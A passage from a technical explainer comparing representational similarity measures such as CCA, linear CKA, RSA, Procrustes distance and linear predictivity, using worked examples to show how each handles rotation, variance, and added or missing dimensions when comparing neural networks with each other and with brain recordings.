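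Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear measure of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues tried a measure that decreases with the distance between two examples, and in most experiments the results were similar to those of linear CKA. Linear CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained image classifiers far more reliably than CCA did.

### What a downstream reader pays

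Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive both scores from a single account of how other parts of a system might use a representation. In this account, one downstream unit approximates a target signal with a weighted sum of X's features, and another approximates the same target from Y's features. Each uses the weights that best balance matching the target against a penalty. The dot product of the two outputs measures how well the representations agree on that target, and averaging it over random targets gives a general score.

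Penalizing the strength of the unit's output gives mean squared CCA after normalization, if the two representations have the same number of features. Penalizing the squared weights gives linear CKA. Harvey and colleagues interpret the output penalty as the energy used by activity and the weight penalty as the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses.

In the worked example, a unit that reads Y needs a weight of 0.1 to recover u at length 1, but a weight of 10 to recover x₂. If the penalty is the squared weight, it is 10,000 times as large for x₂. This gives a reason to discount faint signals even in a finished network, which the training argument does not. But the argument assumes that strong connections are undesirable and that targets are uncorrelated from one example to the next. Real tasks are not random in this way, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that sets of fixed targets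 might make more sense in particular settings.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists were comparing tables of relations between examples well before linear CKA reached deep learning. In their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher calculates how far apart each system's responses are for every pair of stimuli, which gives a representational dissimilarity matrix for each system, and then compares the two matrices.

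Linear CKA and one common form of RSA differ only in a centering step, as Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. The squared distance between examples i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is the table of dot products. Centering D means subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ along each column, so both disappear, leaving −2 times the centered K. The factor of −2 applies to both systems and cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared distances, centering and a cosine comparison is therefore the same as linear CKA.

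Centering affects the score. Suppose two systems have one unit each and respond to three images with (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). The responses are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances between the images are (4, 1, 1) in one system and (0, 9, 9) in the other, and without centering their cosine is 18/54 = 1/3. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, points out that the uncentered score cannot fall below 1/3 for any three points in the plane. For the same data, the Pearson correlation of the two lists of squared distances is −1.

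RSA therefore refers to a family of scores, and not all of them share linear CKA's invariances. The equivalence does not cover versions that compare the ranks of the distances. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses another common version, in which the distance between two stimuli is one minus the correlation of their responses across units. That distance depends on each stimulus's average response across units, which changes under rotation, so the score is not invariant to rotation. Such details may help explain why RSA and linear CKA agree only moderately in practice. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two correlated at 0.64 across a large collection of models. Ridge regression, a penalized form of linear prediction, correlated slightly better with each, at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA. Many models in that collection had random filters and performed poorly,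 so the agreement could differ among well-trained networks.

### Procrustes distance

For representations with the same number of features, Procrustes distance is

smallest ‖X − YR‖ over all rotations and reflections R.

If the representations have different numbers of columns, we can add columns of zeros to the smaller one. Expanding the square, as for whitened data, gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. In the worked example, those singular values are 8 and 0.1, so the squared distance is 2 + 100.01 − 16.2 = 85.81, and the distance is 9.26. Most of this distance comes from Y being much larger than X overall.

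To remove overall size, we can scale both representations to length 1 before the rotation and report the cosine of the angle that remains:

rotation-only cosine = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

For the pair, this is 8.1/(√2 × 10.0005) = 0.57. It is higher than linear CKA because Procrustes adds the singular values, while linear CKA adds their squares. The faint match on x₂ makes up 1.2% of the Procrustes sum, still very little but about 80 times its share in linear CKA.

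Procrustes has the advantage of producing an explicit map from one system to the other. Kornblith and colleagues mention earlier work in which the best rotation outperformed CCA at aligning word representations from different languages. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) group Procrustes with CCA and linear regression as measures that fit such a map, and put RSA and CKA in a separate category. The division is not sharp, however, because Procrustes distance can also be calculated from the two tables of dot products alone.

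Procrustes is the stricter of the two rotation-invariant scores. Suppose we scale both representations to length 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between them and d² the average squared difference between their downstream readouts under a penalty on weights. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that

P² ≤ √(r · d²),

where r is the effective number of dimensions in which the two tables of dot products differ. A small P always forces d² to be small, but a small d² guarantees a small P only if r is also small. For example, if d² is 0.01, P² is at most 0.14 when r is 2, but may be as large as 1 when r is 100. The largest possible P² is 2. *Contravariance Theory* proves that near-perfect linear CKA does guarantee a good Procrustes fit once we allow for overall scale. The two results are compatible, since the bound above also goes to zero with d². They differ over high but imperfect scores,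 which are the usual case for real networks.

### Distances that add up

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, approach the problem from the analyses that researchers run after comparing representations. A study of hundreds of networks might group them into clusters or find each network's nearest neighbors. Many such methods come with guarantees only if the dissimilarity is a metric, which means that it satisfies three conditions:

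- It is zero exactly when the two representations are equivalent.
- It is the same in both directions.
- The distance from X to Z is never greater than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z.

The last condition is the triangle inequality. In clustering, it ensures that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other.

One minus mean CCA violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three representations have one feature each, and the features are signals at angles of 0°, 30° and 60° in a plane. Mean CCA is 0.87 between neighbors and 0.50 between the two ends. The dissimilarities are then 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, so the dissimilarity between the ends is almost twice the sum of the other two. Taking the arccosine of mean CCA fixes this by turning each cosine back into an angle, which gives distances of 30°, 30° and 60°.

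The repair works for any number of features p, as long as both representations have the same number. After whitening, each representation has length √p, so scaling it to length 1 puts it on a sphere, where angles satisfy the triangle inequality. The best rotation of whitened Y toward whitened X gives an angle whose cosine is (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p)/p, which is mean CCA. This angle also satisfies the triangle inequality. If we rotate Y to fit Z as well as possible, and then apply to both the rotation that best fits Z to X, the angle between Y and X is at most the sum of the Y-to-Z and Z-to-X distances. The two rotations combine into one rotation of Y, so the best rotation of Y toward X gives an angle no larger than that sum.

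The argument fails when the numbers of features differ and the divisor is p₁. For example, mean CCA is 1 between [x₁, x₂] and each of [x₁] and [x₂], so both distances are 0°, but [x₁] and [x₂] are 90° apart. The angle on the sphere uses √(p₁p₂) as the divisor instead, which gives distances of 45°, 45° and 90°.

Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues measured dissimilarity as one minus the rotation-only cosine and found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks. Using the corresponding angle instead changed how the brain regions clustered, although the two clusterings were still about 85% similar.

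The metric argument gives no reason for or against whitening, because linear CKA is also a cosine and its arccosine is therefore a metric too. The argument does count against linear predictivity, which generally gives different values in the two directions.

### Partial whitening

The same framework joins CCA to the rotation-only distance. Williams and colleagues transform each representation by

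X_α = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)), with α between 0 and 1.

They then scale both matrices to length 1, rotate one to match the other as closely as possible, and take the angle between them. At α = 0, X_α is the whitened matrix Q_X, and with equal numbers of features the angle is the arccosine of mean CCA. At α = 1, X_α is X, and the angle is the rotation-only distance. Values in between shrink the differences in variance without removing them. Every value of α gives a metric.

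In the worked example, X is already white and does not change. Y becomes [(1 + 9α)u, (1 − 0.9α)x₂], and the cosine falls as α rises:

| α | Length of the u column | Length of the x₂ column | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

Williams and colleagues say that α usually has to be above 0 in practice, because the inverse in the formula is unstable when some directions have almost no variance.

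At values of α between 0 and 1, the result depends on the units of measurement. If we multiply all of Y by 10, the cosine at α = 0.1 falls from 0.82 to 0.63, while the cosines at α = 0 and α = 1 stay the same. Formulas for partial whitening also differ. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams describe one that mixes the identity matrix with the covariance matrix before taking the inverse square root. It agrees with the formula above at α = 0 and α = 1 but not in between. A reported α is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the scaling of the data.

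### Linear predictivity

Linear predictivity drops the requirement that a comparison be the same in both directions. For predicting X from Y, the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (smallest ‖X − YB‖² over all matrices B) / ‖X‖² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

Only the predictor, Y, is whitened. In terms of principal components, each squared correlation is weighted by λᵢ, the variance of the predicted representation along its i-th component, and the predictor's variance does not affect the result.

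In the worked example, Y explains 64% of x₁ and all of x₂. These signals have equal variance in X, so R² is (0.64 + 1)/2 = 0.82. In the other direction, X explains 64% of 10u and all of 0.1x₂, but 10u has almost all of Y's variance, so R² is 0.64.

Neuroscientists often want this kind of one-way answer. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) describes linear regression and RSA as common choices for comparing models with brains. An electrode array records only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, so a good model should contain signals that are missing from the recording. Suppose a model exactly reproduces a brain area with 1,000 independent signals of equal variance, and the electrodes pick up 100 of them. Prediction from model to recording gives an R² of 1, which correctly reflects the model's accuracy. Prediction from recording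 to model gives 0.10 and linear CKA gives 0.32, both low because the recording lacks the other 900 signals.

Mean squared CCA would also be 1 here, because it divides by the smaller of the two feature counts. When the recording is the smaller representation, mean squared CCA differs from one-way R² only in whitening the recorded signals. Whitening makes weak patterns across the neurons count as much as strong ones, which is risky if the weak patterns are mostly noise.

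### Ridge penalties and held-out tests

A regression with many features can fit the noise in its training data, so researchers rarely use the plain R². They add a penalty and test on new examples. Ridge regression chooses B to minimize

‖X − YB‖² + γ‖B‖²,

where a larger γ favors smaller weights. *Only Brains Align with Brains* shows a typical procedure. It fits ridge regressions from model features to brain-scan signals with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on four fifths of the training data and checks on the rest. The reported R² comes from a separate test set.

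Plain regression gives the same score after any invertible map of the predictor, but ridge regression with a fixed γ does so only after a rotation. In the worked example, reading x₂ from Y takes a weight of 10, which ridge regression penalizes. With γ = 1, the R² for predicting X from Y falls from 0.82 to 0.33, but for the remixed Y it falls only to 0.73.

Ridge penalties can also link most of the scores in a single formula. Kornblith and colleagues add one penalty for X and another for Y to CCA, then normalize. With both penalties at zero, the formula gives mean squared CCA. With a very large penalty on X and none on Y, it gives the R² for predicting X from Y, and with very large penalties on both, it gives linear CKA. They still advise against tuning the penalties for exploratory work. Cross-validation would choose values that predict well on new examples, but the meaning of "similarity"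 would then vary between comparisons.

Noise in the recordings requires a further correction. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model cannot predict single responses perfectly. Feather and colleagues divide the measured correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. The first is the agreement between the neuron's average responses in two halves of the trials, and the second is the agreement between predictions fitted on each half. If the measured correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.67. They recommend taking the median over neurons so that a few extreme values do not dominate.

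With very noisy data, even this may not be enough. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found that ridge regression could not adequately predict individual neurons, so it instead predicted the first three principal components of the brain data from 20 components of the model, with 40 stimuli for training and eight for testing. It also reduced the data to three components before running CCA. Both scores therefore describe only the strongest patterns in the recording, which blurs the difference between a method that weights by variance and one that does not.

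### How flexible, and in which direction

Linear regression has more freedom than a rotation, but this would only make it easier to fit noise if a rotation were enough to map one system onto another. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tested this using the final layers of four networks and scans of people looking at photographs. For each of 515 held-out images, the researchers predicted the brain response and ranked the actual responses by their similarity to the prediction. With a rotation-like map that allows for different numbers of dimensions, the best model ranked the correct response first for 29% of images, and the best average rank was 13.3. With ridge regression, these figures were 51% and 5.9. The rotation-like map did much better than chance, but ridge regression predicted unseen responses considerably better.

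In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) look for the strictest class of maps that still predicts one subject's brain responses from another's, then use that class to compare models with brains. Across seven human visual areas, ridge regression best predicted one person's responses from another's. It also separated different brain areas better than soft matching, a stricter method that pairs individual units. A strict method can separate areas poorly because it fails to recognize the same area in two people.

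Linear maps also have limits. In simulated populations of networks that differed only in their random seeds and the order of their training data, the intermediate layers were close to linearly related before the nonlinear activation function, but linear regression predicted them only moderately well after it. A map that undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear transformation and then restored the nonlinearity predicted them much better. CCA and every alternative discussed here would miss this relation if applied only to the activity after the nonlinearity.

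Thobani and colleagues also reject the custom of predicting only from model to brain. Predictions in that direction barely distinguished between several models of human visual cortex, while predictions from brain to model separated them strongly and favored a model whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, in line with earlier evidence. Predicting from brain to model can also expose features in the model that have no counterpart in the brain. But it works less well when electrodes miss most of the neurons, which Thobani and colleagues list as a question for future work. One-way prediction is therefore easier to justify for sparse recordings than for scans that cover a whole area.

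High predictivity does not establish that two systems compute the same function, either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied linear networks, in which many different hidden representations can produce the same function. The R² between hidden layers was only slightly higher for networks that computed the same function than for networks that computed different ones. It depended most on whether the representations were specific to the task.

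### What each score ignores

The values below are for the worked example, with the original Y = [10u, 0.1x₂] and the remixed Y = [u + x₂, u − x₂]. Rotation includes reflection and reordering.

| Score | Original Y | Remixed Y | Changes that never affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.90 | 0.90 | Any invertible linear map of X or Y |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.82 | 0.82 | Any invertible linear map of X or Y |
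| Linear CKA, or centered RSA with squared distances | 0.45 | 0.82 | Rotation and uniform scaling of X or Y |
| Rotation-only cosine | 0.57 | 0.90 | Rotation and uniform scaling of X or Y |
| Procrustes distance (0 means a perfect fit) | 9.26 | 0.95 | Rotation of X or Y |
| Partial whitening, cosine at α = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 | Rotation of X or Y |
| Linear predictivity, X from Y | 0.82 | 0.82 | Any invertible linear map of Y; rotation and uniform scaling of X |
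| Linear predictivity, Y from X | 0.64 | 0.82 | Any invertible linear map of X; rotation and uniform scaling of Y |
| Ridge prediction of X from Y, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | Rotation of Y; rotation and uniform scaling of X |

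## Whether adding dimensions raises the score

Both representations in the worked example had two columns, but real comparisons usually involve different numbers of columns. A researcher may compare a layer of 512 units with one of 2,048, or a model with thousands of units with a recording of 100 neurons. If extra columns raise a score by themselves, wide systems will look similar to everything, and if they lower it, a model will score lower for containing signals that the recording missed.

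### One shared signal out of two

Let a, b, c and d₁, d₂, … be centered, mutually uncorrelated signals of length 1, and start with X = [a, b] and Y = [a, c]. The two representations share only a. Their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which squaring doesn't change, so mean CCA and mean squared CCA are both 0.5. Linear CKA and the rotation-only cosine are both 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Each representation explains half of the other's variance. Since every score starts at 0.5, any later difference between the scores comes from the added dimensions.

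The algebra below assumes enough data to know every correlation exactly. Gröger and colleagues found that width alone inflates the raw scores when there are few examples, which is a separate problem.

In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the ranks of the two representations, with p₁ the smaller. The table shows mean CCA with its usual divisor, p₁, and with √(p₁p₂), the divisor used to calculate the angle between representations of unequal size. The last two columns give linear predictivity in each direction.

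| Change to the pair | Mean CCA, divisor p₁ | Mean CCA, divisor √(p₁p₂) | Linear CKA | Rotation-only cosine | X from Y | Y from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero columns added | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a present ten times in both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Six unrelated columns added to Y | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
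| Y grown to eight columns that include b | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| b added to Y at a millionth of its strength | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

### Zeros and copies

Adding a column of zeros doesn't change linear CKA, the rotation-only cosine or linear predictivity, because the column contributes nothing to any sum of products. For CCA, a zero column in Y leaves YᵀY without an inverse, so whitening has to use the column span instead. The canonical correlations are still 1 and 0, but a program that divides by the number of columns instead of the rank gives 1/4 when both representations gain two zero columns. Zero columns can occur in practice when a rectified linear unit never activates on the chosen examples.

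Now let a appear ten times in both representations. A rotation turns ten identical columns into one column of length √10 and nine columns of zeros, so copying a signal is the same as strengthening it. With k copies, a accounts for k of the k + 1 units of variance in each representation, and the other representation predicts all of it. This gives

- linear predictivity = rotation-only cosine = k/(k + 1)
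- linear CKA = k²/(k² + 1)

For k = 10, these are 10/11 = 0.91 and 100/101 = 0.99. Mean CCA remains 0.5 because the copies don't change either span, so the rank is still two.

Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, give a useful reading of the rise in linear CKA. They measure the effective number of dimensions in one representation by the participation ratio,

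(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of components if all variances are equal, and approaches 1 if a single component dominates. They define an effective number of shared dimensions in the same spirit, and show that linear CKA is the shared number divided by the geometric mean of the two separate numbers. Originally, X and Y have two effective dimensions each and share one. With ten copies of a, each has 1.20 effective dimensions and they share 1.19. X and Y still disagree about b and c, but b and c now hardly count.

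If only Y contains the copies, linear CKA rises to 0.70 and the rotation-only cosine to 0.67, and neither can exceed 0.71 however many copies we add. Linear predictivity of X from Y stays at 0.5 because it whitens the predictor.

Whether the rise is a fault depends on why the copies are there. If two brain areas both devote most of their neurons to one signal, they have a real similarity in how they allocate their neurons. If an electrode array sits in a cluster of similarly tuned neurons, a score that ignores the number of copies is preferable, because that number reflects where the electrodes were placed.

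However, adding copies leaves CCA unchanged only if the copies are exact. Suppose each of the ten copies in X and in Y carries its own unrelated noise, a millionth as strong as a. The differences between the copies are then faint new directions, which whitening makes as strong as any other. Each representation now has rank 11. The canonical correlations are almost exactly 1 for a and 0 for the other ten directions, so mean CCA falls from 0.5 to 0.09, while the other scores stay the same as with exact copies. Redundant units in trained networks are more likely to be near copies than exact ones, so this case is probably more realistic.

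### Unrelated signals

Next, Y gains six unrelated columns and becomes [a, c, d₁, …, d₆]. The canonical correlations with X are still 1 and 0, so mean CCA with divisor p₁ = 2 remains 0.5. The score for predicting X from Y also remains 0.5, because the new columns are unrelated to X. In the other direction, X explains only one of Y's eight columns. Linear CKA and the rotation-only cosine divide by the size of Y in different ways, but with columns of equal length both equal 1/(√2 × √8) = 0.25. Mean CCA with the divisor √(2 × 8) = 4 is also 0.25.

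Linear CKA depends more on the norm of the padding columns than on their number. Replacing the six padding columns with a single unrelated column that has ten times the norm of the others reduces linear CKA to 0.007 and the rotation-only cosine to 0.07. Mean CCA with the usual divisor doesn't change.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a result about a close relative of this padding. They take a layer's activity, shift some of the examples by the same distance in one direction, and compare the result with the original. If the layer's activity did not vary in that direction before, the shift amounts to adding one column. As the distance grows, linear CKA approaches a limit that can be very low. When only one of n examples moves, the limit is

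(1/(n − 1)) × (squared length of that example / average squared length) × √(participation ratio),

where length means distance from the mean. Take 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 100 and an image of average length. Moving that one image far enough brings linear CKA between the layer and its altered copy down to 0.001.

Mean CCA barely changes in the same situation. Every weighted sum of features that gives no weight to the shifted direction is identical in both versions, so in a layer with p independent features at least p − 1 canonical correlations equal 1. For 512 features, mean CCA is at least 0.998. Davari and colleagues point out that the next layer can ignore the shift if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. In that case CCA better reflects what the network does. The limit requires a very large shift, but the problem also occurs outside the limit. Davari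 and colleagues could also raise or lower linear CKA in trained networks without much effect on the networks' behavior.

### A representation inside a larger one

Suppose instead that Y grows to eight columns that include b, so that Y = [a, b, c, d₁, …, d₅]. Y now contains everything in X, so both canonical correlations are 1. Mean CCA with divisor p₁ is therefore 1, and so is the score for predicting X from Y. The other symmetric scores count both shared signals but divide by a larger total. Linear CKA is 2/(√2 × √8) = 0.5, the rotation-only cosine is 2/(√2 × √8) = 0.5, and mean CCA with the other divisor is 2/4 = 0.5. These three scores are unchanged because the increase from adding b here exactly offsets the decrease from adding five signals that X lacks.

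Extra columns can raise the score even if they were not designed to match X. Suppose the stimuli vary in 1,000 independent ways, a recording X captures a random 100-dimensional subspace of those signals, and a model captures a random q-dimensional subspace. With equal variance in every direction, the model predicts on average q/1,000 of the recording's variance. A model with 100 dimensions would explain 10% and one with 400 would explain 40%, even though both subspaces are random. Linear CKA would also rise, from about 0.10 to about 0.20, because the overlap grows more than the divisor. The effect remains with ample data and with either divisor. Unrelated columns leave the prediction of X unchanged only if they are uncorrelated with X, and in systems that respond to the same stimuli they often won't be.

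### Faint copies

In the last row of the table, Y = [a, c, εb], with ε equal to one millionth. Whitening divides the new column by its length and restores b to full strength. The canonical correlations are 1 and 1, so mean CCA with divisor p₁ jumps to 1. The third dimension in Y makes the other divisor √6, which gives 2/2.45 = 0.82. Linear CKA is

(1 + ε²) / (√2 × √(2 + ε⁴)),

which exceeds 0.5 by less than one part in a trillion. The rotation-only cosine rises by about one part in two million.

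Mean CCA would make the same jump for any ε above zero, because the score depends only on whether b is present. In practice, programs treat directions below some cutoff as empty, so b counts only if it is above that cutoff. SVCCA sets the cutoff high enough to discard b here, so its score stays at 0.5.

Linear predictivity has the same problem. The score for predicting X from Y also reaches 1, because an unpenalized regression can multiply εb by a million. Under any ordinary ridge penalty, a weight that large would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the prediction error.

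Whether partial whitening avoids this depends on the formula. The main formula that Williams and colleagues use gives εb a length of αε + (1 − α), which is about 0.5 at α = 0.5 however small ε is, so adding the column raises the cosine from 0.50 to 0.71. With the alternative formula, which mixes the identity matrix with the covariance matrix, the new column's length stays at about one millionth at α = 0.5, and the cosine stays at 0.50.

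Giaffar and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, using pairs of ten-dimensional data sets that shared five dimensions, with variance falling off from one dimension to the next. The effective number of shared dimensions was 3.1 when the shared dimensions had the most variance and 0.1 when they had the least. Counting the statistically significant canonical correlations gave five in both cases. That is the correct number of shared dimensions, but it does not distinguish data sets that share most of their activity from those that share almost none.

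Copying or rescaling a representation's existing dimensions therefore doesn't change its CCA score. With the usual divisor, though, a representation can still score higher by adding dimensions until it contains the other one. Because CCA ignores variance, even faint copies of the other representation's dimensions count as much as strong ones. A different divisor can change how containment is scored, but it can't make faint copies count less than strong ones.

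### Where the other divisor comes from

The divisor √(p₁p₂) follows from treating mean CCA as the cosine of an angle. Williams and colleagues derive the angle for whitened representations with equal numbers of features. To extend it to unequal numbers:

1. Whiten both representations. Every column of Q_X and Q_Y has length 1, so the matrices as a whole have lengths √p₁ and √p₂.
2. Add p₂ − p₁ columns of zeros to Q_X, so that both have p₂ columns. Its length is still √p₁.
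3. Rotate Q_Y to fit the padded Q_X. The largest possible sum of products between their entries is still ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁, because the zeros add only further zeros to the list of singular values.
4. Divide by the two lengths to get the cosine, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/√(p₁p₂).

The whitening has to come before the padding, because a representation with zero columns has no inverse covariance matrix.

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) gives the general form of steps 2 to 4 for data that need not be white. It also shows that the formula works directly for unequal widths, so there is no need to add the zeros in practice. The resulting angle still satisfies the triangle inequality because it depends only on the two tables of dot products between examples, which are the same size whatever the widths.

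With the new divisor, the score is the usual mean CCA multiplied by √(p₁/p₂), so it cannot exceed √(p₁/p₂). A layer of rank 512 can score at most 0.5 against a layer of rank 2,048, even if the larger layer contains the smaller one completely. Both divisors give the same ranking when all pairs have the same sizes, but the rankings can differ when sizes vary, for instance when one recording is compared with increasingly wide models.

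The same choice exists in older statistics, where it has caused some confusion over names. Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination (GCD), introduced in 1974, starts from the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan (1984), in *Matrix Correlation*, define it for two matrices of equal width and divide by that width, the number of columns. Kornblith and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues use Yanai's name for mean squared CCA, which divides by the smaller width. The R function documented in *gcd.coef {subselect}* divides by the square root of the product of the two widths, which makes the GCD equal to linear CKA on whitened data. These definitions agree if and only if the widths are equal.

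In an example on the manual page, the choice of divisor determines whether adding a dimension raises or lowers the score. The example compares two measurements of iris flowers with the principal components of all four measurements. The GCD is 0.60 against the first component alone and 0.77 against the first two. Multiplying by the divisors recovers the squared correlations, which show that the two measurements explain 85% of the variance of the first component and 68% of the second. Mean squared CCA with the smaller size as the divisor therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.77 when the second component is added.

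Dividing by √(p₁p₂) has its own weakness, because even very faint noise can halve the score. If the six unrelated columns added to Y are a millionth as strong as a and c, linear CKA and the rotation-only cosine hardly change. But p₂ is still 8, so mean CCA with this divisor still falls to 0.25.

Klabunde and colleagues describe another measure, maximum matching similarity, which is the number of matched units divided by p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are now the numbers of columns. A unit counts as matched if the matched units of the other representation can reproduce its activity closely enough. The original pair scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the pair in which Y contains X scores (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4. But the score rises to 20/22 = 0.91 if each representation in the original pair has ten copies of unit a, because the measure counts units and not dimensions. Klabunde and colleagues also describe the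 measure as unaffected by invertible linear maps, but this cannot be true in general. If we replace X = [a, b] with [a + b, a − b], neither of the new units has a close match in Y = [a, c], and with a strict tolerance the score falls from 0.5 to 0.

### Padding or trimming

Another way to make the sizes equal is to reduce both representations to the same number of principal components. Williams and colleagues offer this and zero-padding as alternatives, and Klabunde and colleagues list both as recommended techniques, but the two methods can give very different results.

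The eight-column Y that contains a and b can be trimmed to two components to match X. If all eight variances are equal, principal component analysis does not favor any direction. If a and b are 1% stronger than the rest, trimming keeps those two and mean CCA is 1. If c and d₁ are 1% stronger, trimming keeps them instead and mean CCA is 0. Whitening, zero-padding and dividing by √(p₁p₂) give 0.5 in both cases. The example is extreme because the variances are nearly tied, but a cutoff far down a long list of components may well fall among near ties.

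Trimming has an advantage for faint signals because it discards the millionth-strength copy of b and keeps the score at 0.5, whereas zero-padding gives 0.82. However, trimming also makes the score depend on variance before whitening. As with SVCCA, an invertible linear map can change which components trimming keeps, and copying a signal ten times can raise its rank by variance.

Both methods are in use:

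- Williams and colleagues reduced the responses of 48 mouse brain regions to 100 principal components each.
- *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) maps every layer to 100 dimensions and whitens fully.
- *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components on each side and averages the squared canonical correlations over ten.
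- *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) compares text models that describe the same scientific articles with different numbers of coordinates. For its rotation-only comparison, it treats the shorter descriptions as if they had extra coordinates of zero.

These studies pad or trim to prepare their data. Few experiments appear to add copies, unrelated signals or faint signals to real activity and record how each score changes. The table of five cases therefore rests on algebra, and how often real networks resemble each case is largely unknown.

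### Whether containment should count as a match

What score containment should get is partly a matter of choice. Ramsay and colleagues set out four minimal conditions for a correlation between matrices: it must ignore overall scale, give the same value in both directions, be 1 when the matrices are proportional, and be 0 exactly when their columns are uncorrelated. They leave open which other pairs should score 1, and treat that as a choice about which aspects of a relationship to capture.

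However, a score that treats containment as a perfect match, as dividing by p₁ does, can't be used as a distance because it breaks the triangle inequality. Any two representations X and Y are both contained in [X, Y], which has the columns of both, so each is at distance zero from [X, Y]. The triangle inequality would then require X and Y to be at distance zero from each other, however different they are. A study that clusters networks or looks for nearest neighbors should use √(p₁p₂) or another score that accounts for the dimensions missing from either representation.

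Researchers who compare models with brains, by contrast, want a model that contains all the recorded signals to score 1, whatever else it contains, because recordings are sparse. If a model perfectly reproduces 1,000 signals but the electrodes pick up only 100 of them, dividing by √(p₁p₂) gives it a score of only 0.32, the same as linear CKA. Recording fewer neurons would lower the score further without any change in the model, so the penalty reflects the limits of the equipment.

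*Contravariance Theory* offers two replies to the worry that a wide enough model will contain almost anything. First, neurons respond to stimuli in highly nonlinear ways, so a set of arbitrary nonlinear functions is very unlikely to span their responses. Second, in many domains, different layers of a model best match different brain areas, in the same order as the anatomy, and width alone gives no reason to expect that order. This pattern is not universal, but it is good evidence that width isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't establish how much of any particular score is due to width, and the random subspaces above show that the amount can be substantial.

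The paper's formal definition of a match is stricter than containment. Two networks are weakly equivalent at a layer if an affine map takes the activity of one exactly onto that of the other without merging distinct states. The second network may have more units, but the extra units cannot add new signals, so the two column spans must be equal. A layer with extra copies still passes this test, but the eight-column Y that contains X fails because its span is larger than X's.

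Padding also weakens the guarantee in the paper's main theorem, which concerns networks that are weakly equivalent at two adjacent layers. If the task forces a layer to use at least m of its d units, then under some technical conditions, at least a fraction m/d of the units match individually, up to rescaling. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the task needs most of the layer's units. With m = 100, it covers every unit in a layer of 100 but only a quarter of the units in a layer of 400.

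Much of the disagreement comes from using one number to describe a relationship with two directions. Dividing the sum of squared canonical correlations by p₁ gives the share of the smaller representation that the larger one contains, and dividing it by p₂ gives the share of the larger one that the smaller one contains. Dividing by √(p₁p₂) gives the geometric mean of the two shares. For the original pair the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and for the pair in which Y contains X they are 1 and 0.25. Both pairs have a geometric mean of 0.5, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish partial overlap from complete containment. Reporting both shares, together with the two ranks, makes the difference clear.

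## Whether low-variance directions should count

Mean CCA gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones, while linear CKA gives them very little. Which is better depends on whether the low-variance directions in real networks and brains carry signals that the system uses or mostly noise. Researchers have tested this mainly in cases where they have independent reasons to think certain representations are more alike than others.

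### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. They then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer in another. They assumed that a good similarity score should be highest for the layer at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so there were nine candidates and guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

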